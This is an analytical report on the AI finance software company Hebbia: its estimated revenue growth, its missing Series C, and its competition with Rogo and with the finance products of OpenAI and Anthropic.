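Sacra's estimates imply that ARR grew 76% in 2025 and another 60% in the first eight months of 2026, a pace that would roughly double it over a full year. Growth seems to have sped up, which is unusual for a software company as it gets larger. The Information's *Rogo, Hebbia Revenue Rises as Claude Finance Threat Looms*, from about early September 2026, also reported that revenue was increasing.

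Wheller gave Ballvé a higher growth rate. He said Hebbia was growing by more than 100% a year and hoped to speed up over the next eighteen months. If he said this in mid-2025, ARR should have been above $26 million, twice the figure for July 2024. Sacra's estimates suggest about $23 million. The gap is small enough that Sacra may have guessed low, or Wheller may have been comparing revenue over different periods.

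The only revenue growth figure Hebbia has announced since the round is for EMEA, where it reported a 373% increase between its 2025 and 2026 financial years. Without a starting amount, it is hard to tell how much this added to the company's total revenue. A rise from $500,000 to about $2.4 million would be a 373% increase. The starting amount was probably no more than $3.5 million, because a 373% increase on anything larger would add more than the $13 million in revenue that Sacra estimates the whole company added in 2025.

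In its section on risks, Sacra warns that the last public ARR figure was the $13 million from mid-2024, and that heavier use of the software could have come from the same number of paid seats. The $48 million is therefore best treated as a rough guide. At list prices, it would pay for 4,800 Professional seats or about 16,000 Lite seats.

Simplify also says that Hebbia's daily users tripled between May and August 2026, and credits Matrix 2.0. Simplify cites no source, and Matrix 2.0 came out only in August, so it can hardly explain a rise that began in May.

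### Why has there been no Series C?

Hebbia announced its Series B 22 months after its Series A. Another 29 months had passed by December 2026 without a Series C, although Hebbia seems to have raised an undisclosed amount in February 2026. Simplify counts the lack of a new round against the company because its rivals have been raising money.

Hebbia may not have needed more money, so a long gap between rounds does not show that it tried to raise some and failed. Suppose 100 employees cost $30 million a year in pay, benefits and office space, or about $65 million between the round and August 2026. Customers paid roughly $55 million for subscriptions over the same period, based on Sacra's estimates. Hebbia also had to pay for language models and FlashDocs, but unless those bills were very large, much of the Series B money should be left. That would give its founder a good reason to wait, since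 selling new shares would reduce existing shareholders' stakes.

No investor has publicly valued Hebbia since 2024, and it is hard to predict what a new valuation would be. The leading private AI companies were valued at an average of 57 times revenue in November 2026, which would make Hebbia worth about $2.7 billion. But those companies were growing by 480% a year. If investors paid the same multiple relative to growth for Hebbia, with ARR doubling each year, they would value it at about 12 times revenue, or roughly $570 million. That is less than its 2024 valuation, and a company with money in the bank would have little reason to accept it.

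## Can Hebbia hold its market against rivals and model developers?

Hebbia can probably keep customers who need to compare hundreds of private documents, but its valuation has fallen well behind that of its closest rival, Rogo. Investors valued Rogo at $3.75 billion in November 2026, more than five times Hebbia's last known valuation. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models Hebbia runs on, also sell the same banks finance products that use much of the same data. Hebbia's best defences are that it can use both developers' models and that it adapts its software to each firm.

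### Who controls what?

Four kinds of company sell banks and investors AI or the material it needs. PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker’s 2 a.m. Shift* (2026) divides the market in a similar way.

| Group | Examples | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Data owners | PitchBook, LSEG, Daloopa | Financial figures that are expensive to collect |
| Content owners | Bloomberg, AlphaSense | News and research, sold with their own software |
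| Application companies | Hebbia, Rogo | Software built around an analyst's work |
| Model developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | The language models |

The data owners have the safest position because they sell to both start-ups and model developers, so they earn money whichever wins. The London Stock Exchange Group lets Rogo's customers search its database of more than 1.5 million mergers and acquisitions if they already pay for its Workspace product. It also supplies news to OpenAI's finance product.

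Bloomberg and AlphaSense sell to the banks that Hebbia wants as customers. Hebbia owns neither the models nor the market data its customers use, so its business depends on its software and customer relationships.

### Rogo's rise

Rogo's founders knew its market from working in banking. According to Bloomberg's *Junior Bankers Sick of Grunt Work Build an AI Tool* (2026), Gabriel Stengel left the investment bank Lazard in 2021 to build the software with John Willett, a former JPMorgan banker. They worked at Stengel's kitchen table while three flatmates, all bankers, spent their nights on spreadsheets and slides.

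| Date | Deal | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Series B, led by Thrive Capital | $50 million | up to $350 million |
| October 2025, announced January 2026 | Series C, led by Sequoia Capital | $75 million | $750 million |
| April 2026 | Series D, led by Kleiner Perkins | $160 million | $2 billion |
| September 2026 | Investment by five banks | about $30 million | – |
| November 2026 | New round | – | $3.75 billion |

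Mascarenhas and Ramaswamy reported the first valuation before the deal closed, in *Thrive Capital Leads New Deal in Wall Street AI Startup Rogo*. Rogo's *Our $160M Series D and the Road Ahead* confirms the amount and investors for the April round. The latest valuation comes from Davies's *Morning Coffee*, a column for finance workers.

Rogo's valuation rose from $750 million to $2 billion in about six months. Bloomberg's *Sequoia Invests in AI Tool That Could Replace Junior Bankers* (2025) reported the $750 million valuation on 28 October 2025. Some accounts say the rise took three months, but they count from January 2026, when Rogo announced its Series C.

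Barclays, BNP Paribas, Citi, MUFG and Société Générale made the September investment, some of them through their venture funds. It brought the number of banking groups that own shares in Rogo to nine, according to *MUFG Partners with Wall Street Giants to Back Financial AI Startup Rogo* (Gehrke, 2026). At the April valuation, $30 million would buy about 1.5% of the company, or 0.3% for each bank. A bank is unlikely to buy software for thousands of employees just to protect so small an investment, but MUFG does plan to look at using Rogo in its own businesses, and Citi started rolling the software out in November.

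Rogo's customer numbers have also risen quickly. In February 2026 it had more than 25,000 users at 150 institutions, according to *3个月估值翻2倍！这家AI金融独角兽，要抢华尔街分析师“饭碗”了* (2026) from 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site. Chowdhry's *Rogo Raises $160 Million Series D To Scale Agentic AI Platform* gave figures of 35,000 users and 250 institutions in April. By August Rogo had more than 40,000 users at over 300 institutions. The average number of users per institution fell from about 167 to about 133, probably because new customers were smaller or started with small teams.

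Rogo's revenue is less certain. The Chinese profile puts it at more than $15 million for 2025, and 商傳媒's *AI新創Rogo挖角前Grammarly技術長 強化金融AI領導地位* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from July, says ARR grew more than 50% in the previous quarter. If Rogo's ARR was between $15 million and $25 million at the end of 2025 and grew 50% in each of the next two quarters, it would have reached $34 million to $56 million by the middle of 2026. That range includes Sacra's estimate of $48 million for Hebbia in August.

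Investors seem to be paying for Rogo's growth more than its size. Sacra's estimates imply growth of about 19% a quarter for Hebbia in 2026, much less than the 50% reported for Rogo.

On the same assumptions, Rogo earns between $840 and $1,400 a year per user, while Hebbia's cheapest seat costs at least $3,000. Rogo may earn less per user because it charges less, gives large banks big discounts or counts people who rarely use the software. But it has probably reached far more people than Hebbia, and could earn more from them later.

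### How do Rogo and Hebbia differ?

A banker can ask Rogo in a chat window for a five-slide overview of large technology and media deals since 2022, and Rogo plans the task, collects the data and returns a deck with sources in the footnotes. Sacra also describes an agent that can explain, check and edit a valuation model with 40 tabs. If next year's cash flow turns negative, the agent can trace the formulas back to the assumption that caused it.

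Hebbia's Matrix starts with the documents, so it suits a private equity analyst who has 500 contracts to check before a purchase. Rogo suits a banker who needs a comparison of listed companies by the morning. Rogo's customers include Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Wells Fargo and Rothschild, while Hebbia is stronger among asset managers and private equity firms.

Hebbia draws a sharper distinction in its own comparison of the two products, claiming that Rogo can make only one slide at a time, has no custom workflows, lacks controls for confidential deal information and cannot handle a large data room. Other accounts contradict much of this. Sacra describes complete slide decks. The Chinese profile describes controls that separate confidential information between teams, and reports that Rogo and its customers built more than 2,450 custom agents in one week in July 2026. The profile's figures probably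 come from Rogo, so they are not neutral either, but Hebbia's comparison is a poor guide to what Rogo can do now.

Hebbia's account of its own data connections is also confusing. In the comparison, Hebbia says it has no native integration with FactSet or Bloomberg, although it had announced a FactSet partnership by October 2025. It may not count that partnership as a native integration. Hebbia concedes that teams who mainly work with market databases may not get full value from its software.

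Hebbia's and Rogo's products are becoming more alike. In August 2026 Rogo bought Rivanna, whose software reads tens of thousands of deal documents, flags risks and cites the original text. That is close to Hebbia's main business. Hebbia has moved towards Rogo's business with Max for chat and FlashDocs for slides. Both companies now let senior bankers send requests by email. Stengel describes a managing director who sends marked-up slides to Rogo and gets a corrected version in 20 minutes instead of two days.

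Stengel also considers private markets the most important field for Rogo, because so much of the work is still manual. In these markets, investors buy whole companies or lend to them directly. Hebbia's strongest customers work there too, so its lead in large document reviews will probably do less to keep Rogo out unless Hebbia can show that its answers are better.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic sell

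On 10 September 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Financial Services, which it developed with the investment banks Morgan Stanley and Evercore. The product combines GPT-6 Astra with financial data and can produce research, valuation models and client presentations. Users can trace a figure to a particular table or passage, a feature Hebbia has long advertised as one of its strengths.

The product includes data from PitchBook, Daloopa, Crunchbase and LSEG News without customers having to negotiate separate contracts. OpenAI stores and indexes this data itself to make searches faster and more accurate. OpenAI is also working on a shared sign-in for services such as S&P Capital IQ and Moody's, which will give users whatever their firm already pays for. The product has more than 50 other connections, including Datasite, Box and Preqin.

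Administrators can add their firm's Word, Excel and PowerPoint templates, so bankers don't have to reformat each presentation. OpenAI gives no price and asks eligible financial institutions to contact its sales staff. It has started with investment banking and equity research, so for now it competes more directly with Rogo than with Hebbia, but it plans to expand into other parts of finance.

Anthropic entered the market earlier with Claude for Financial Services, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Updates for Finance* describes as the company's first product for a particular industry. The 2025 update covered in the article let Claude work inside Excel and added ready-made instructions for comparing companies and valuing them from future cash flows. Claude could also use data from S&P Capital IQ, PitchBook, Daloopa and Morningstar.

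*Agents for financial services* describes ten agent templates that Anthropic added in May 2026. *Anthropic Launches Claude Finance Agents for Regulated Workflows* gives the example of a banker who gives one of them a list of companies and receives a comparison in Excel, a draft presentation in PowerPoint and a covering note for Outlook. Firms can run the template on an analyst's computer or on Anthropic's platform. Quartz lists other agents that check customers' identities, reconcile ledgers and close the monthly accounts, work that has little to do with Hebbia's business.

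Anthropic does not seem to charge separately for the templates. According to Doolpa's *Anthropic Ships 10 Claude Finance Agents With Microsoft 365* (2026), a post on a small technology site, teams can install them on existing paid plans. A firm that already pays for Claude can therefore try them before deciding whether it also needs a Hebbia seat.

### Why the suppliers might win

The Information reported in about September 2026 that start-ups such as Hebbia and Rogo faced "nagging doubts" about whether OpenAI and Anthropic would destroy them. The case for displacement starts with cost, because Hebbia has to pay a model developer for each token and charge customers enough to cover that bill and its own staff, while the developer pays only what it costs to run the model.

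Running the 500-contract grid described earlier every week on Claude Fable 5.2 would cost Hebbia about $10,800 a year at list prices, even with caching. If Anthropic's own cost were half the list price, it could do the same work for $5,400 and make a profit on a $10,000 seat, while Hebbia would lose money at that price. Hebbia can reduce this disadvantage by using cheaper models for most of the reading, but model developers can use cheaper models too.

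Model developers can also train their models for financial work instead of only writing instructions for them. Nicholas Lin, Anthropic's head of product for financial services, told InvestmentNews (*Anthropic rolls out financial services agents*) that the company uses reinforcement learning on finance topics, without client data. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI plans to train its models to find and interpret the data in its finance product. Hebbia has fine-tuned a model too, but it cannot train GPT or Claude as thoroughly as their developers can.

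Hebbia's access to data protects it less than it used to. Hebbia has connected its software to at least ten outside services, including PitchBook, FactSet, Preqin and Datasite. OpenAI's announcement lists six of them, and Anthropic has added Third Bridge. Data owners have little reason to refuse a model developer as a customer, and the data OpenAI includes is more convenient than a connection that requires a firm to have its own subscription.

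Stengel replies that finance is too small and too fragmented to interest the developers. In an interview translated in 华尔街见闻's *华尔街最火的“金融AI”创始人*, he says that Rogo could reach $5 billion in revenue from detailed work in many small markets. He compares Anthropic pursuing that revenue to someone stopping to pick up a penny, because he describes the company as trying to grow from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

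The developers' actions make this hard to believe. Anthropic chose finance for its first industry product, and OpenAI has spent time with two investment banks and paid for data. Axios' *Anthropic deepens its ties to Wall Street* (2026) reported that Anthropic wants to become Wall Street's preferred AI laboratory. The developers may still leave some difficult work to others, and Hebbia and Rogo give several reasons why they will.

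### Compliance and data rooms

Banks need strict controls over material non-public information, which means undisclosed facts that could move a share price. A team advising on a takeover must keep its files from colleagues who trade the target's shares. If a regulator investigates, the bank also has to show who used the information and what the software did with it. Stengel calls this "pixel perfect" plumbing and doubts that model developers will build it.

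Rogo spent about two years on these controls before selling widely, according to the Chinese profile. It also obtained security certificates and, in 2025, one for managing AI. Hebbia says its customers can set access by role, team, project and individual piece of work.

OpenAI already covers much of this. Firms can control access by role and use separate workspaces as information barriers, and compliance staff can export some of the logs to their own systems. OpenAI does not train its models on a firm's business data by default. Separate workspaces could be awkward for a bank with 40 confidential deals and staff who move between them, so Hebbia's finer controls may still save work. But they are only more convenient, and OpenAI could add similar ones using existing technology. Morgan Stanley and Evercore would have had plenty of reason to ask for such controls.

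Stengel makes a similar argument about data rooms. Buyers and sellers need a secure place to exchange files, connected to the agents that read them, and he believes OpenAI and Anthropic will never want to run one. He may be right, but they do not need to. OpenAI connects to Datasite, as Hebbia does, so its customers can use a data room that someone else runs.

Hebbia's ability to compete depends on how well each product reads the files once it has them. OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many documents its finance product can read at once, or whether it applies the same questions to every document, as Matrix is designed to do. The basic idea is not hard to copy, since a general model could write a program that sends each contract to a separate agent and collects the answers in a spreadsheet, but getting the details right for 500 badly scanned contracts is harder.

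### Fitting the software to each firm

Private equity firms can differ in how they value the same company, which templates they use and which risks they think matter. Hebbia and Rogo both use former bankers to help customers turn their own methods into software. At least 75 people with experience in banking and investing have helped build Rogo's agents, and Rogo sends bankers and engineers to work in customers' offices.

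Rogo set up about 600 seats at the investment bank Baird, trained the staff and kept working with them. A few months later, engagement had reached 95% and the software was completing about 10,000 automated tasks a week. That is nearly 17 per seat, which suggests that people used it for ordinary work. These figures probably come from Rogo, and they do not measure how much time the tasks saved.

A firm that has put its methods into hundreds of agents would find them expensive to move. This protects Hebbia better than compliance does, because each customer needs different work and a competitor cannot copy it all at once. That work is also expensive to provide, since every new customer needs people as well as software.

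Lin told Axios that Anthropic aims to cut "the deployment cycle from months to days", and firms can adapt its templates instead of starting from nothing. OpenAI has its own page for firm templates and used its work with Morgan Stanley and Evercore to decide what to build. Templates cover standard jobs well, but they don't include the reasons one lender rejects a loan that another would accept.

The developers are also moving into this kind of service. Stengel argued in July that their purchases of consulting firms and their growing teams of engineers who work with customers prove that companies need more than a model. This supports his view, but it also means that the developers intend to meet that need themselves. In May 2026 Anthropic unveiled a $1.5 billion joint venture, according to Doolpa's *Anthropic Ships 10 Finance Agents and Microsoft 365 Add-Ins* (2026). Its partners are Goldman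 Sachs and two private equity firms, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, which are the kind of customer Hebbia depends on.

A large bank can also build its own system with Anthropic's templates and a few engineers. Sivulka and Stengel discussed this market on a 2026 Citi panel. According to Zec's (2026) summary in *Citi AI Summit 2026*, specialist AI companies now have to show that a customer could not have built the same product more cheaply itself. The panellists broadly agreed that their present advantages would erode as models improved, though Zec does not say whether Sivulka or Stengel dissented.

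### Can a bank use the best model for each job?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has much reason to put its competitor's best model in its own finance product. Hebbia and Rogo can offer both companies' best models, and use a cheaper model for simple tasks. Rogo has software that chooses the model automatically.

Rogo used the 928 tasks in BIGFINANCEBENCH to test using different models for different kinds of work. According to the Chinese profile, GPT-5.5 did better on mergers and companies' debt and share structures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was better at analysing company results, and Claude Opus 4.7 at private investments and forecasts. Choosing a model by task type and data source scored 4.5 percentage points higher than using the best single model.

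A gain of 4.5 points is useful, but it could disappear if one new model beat all the older ones at everything. The potential savings are larger. In one example from the profile, a task cost $1.26 with a leading model and as little as $0.02 with a lighter one. At Baird's rate of 10,000 tasks a week, the leading model would cost about $655,000 a year ($1,092 per seat) and the lighter one $10,400 ($17 per seat). Real savings would be smaller because many tasks need the stronger model.

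OpenAI and Anthropic also sell cheap models, so either could capture much of the saving by choosing among its own models. But neither could offer customers the other's model when it was better. A bank could pay for both products and let its staff choose, but it would then have to maintain two sets of templates, permissions and logs, which it can avoid by using Hebbia.

Independence also protects the customer if one developer raises its prices or has an outage. It is probably the hardest of Hebbia's advantages for OpenAI and Anthropic to match, because they would have to send business to each other. Its value depends on whether the leading models continue to have different strengths.

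### The example of coding

Software development gives some idea of what happens when suppliers compete with their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding agents, yet Cognition, which makes a rival agent called Devin, has kept growing. Cognition (2026) announced in December that it had raised more than $3 billion at a $78 billion valuation. Its annualized revenue had risen from nearly $900 million in September to over $1.4 billion.

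Other application companies have also grown quickly, according to The Information's *Inside Cognition's Booming Growth, High Cash Burn*, so model developers can enter a market without stopping everyone else in it from growing. But as the title suggests, growth can be expensive, and a company that spends heavily to keep its customers may never earn much from them.

Cognition is also a better precedent for Rogo than for Hebbia. Its revenue rate grew by more than half in about three months, similar to Rogo's reported growth in the spring. Hebbia's estimated ARR took eight months to grow by 60%. If investors believe only the fastest-growing companies will survive, Hebbia will find it harder to raise money on good terms.

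Large banks buy from several companies at once. Goldman Sachs uses Rogo and Cognition and is a partner in Anthropic's joint venture. Citi owns shares in Rogo, uses its software, and has given Cognition's Devin to 14,000 engineers. A bank that buys ChatGPT for Financial Services may therefore keep Hebbia for due diligence, but it may also use ChatGPT's lower price to ask Hebbia for a discount.

### Hebbia as a customer and a competitor

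When Hebbia announced its Series B, it cited its share of OpenAI's daily volume, more than 2%, as a sign of success. Sivulka did not define volume, but he probably meant the amount of text OpenAI processed for developers, since the general public was already using ChatGPT on a huge scale. Such a large share showed how much work customers gave Matrix, but it also meant that OpenAI, as Hebbia's supplier, could see how valuable that work was.

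Hebbia has less influence over its suppliers now. If it spent half of its estimated $48 million in ARR on models, it would pay OpenAI and Anthropic a combined $24 million a year. Stengel expects Anthropic to grow from $100 billion, and $24 million is about 0.02% of that. Losing Hebbia would hardly affect either developer's revenue, but Hebbia would struggle without both. It could fall back on open models, but customers who expect the latest GPT and Claude might leave.

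Neither developer has an obvious reason to cut Hebbia off, since both earn money from Hebbia even when it wins a customer they wanted. If one did, Hebbia would move its work to the other, and other application companies would worry about being cut off too. When OpenAI launched its own finance product, it invited other companies to build specialised financial applications on its models.

Anthropic and OpenAI also use Hebbia in their marketing. Anthropic published its account of Hebbia's work with Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, two months after releasing its finance agents. OpenAI published Hebbia's test results for GPT-6 Astra in November, ten weeks after launching ChatGPT for Financial Services. The results help Hebbia show banks that it has early access to the best models. But they are also evidence that GPT-6 Astra is good at financial research, which gives the same banks a reason to buy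 it directly from OpenAI.

The tests may also help the developers. Hebbia's former bankers know which mistakes matter to an investor, so when they test a model before its release, its developer can learn where it fails. Any improvement then reaches Rogo and the developer's own finance product as well as Hebbia. Hebbia could keep its best tests to itself, but it would have less to offer in return for early access.

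Customers can also use Matrix inside ChatGPT and Claude, and Anthropic opened a marketplace for other companies' software in March 2026, according to Parsers VC. This could bring Hebbia new users cheaply. But a banker who starts every task in ChatGPT may eventually think of Matrix as just one of ChatGPT's tools, and OpenAI would decide how prominently to show it.
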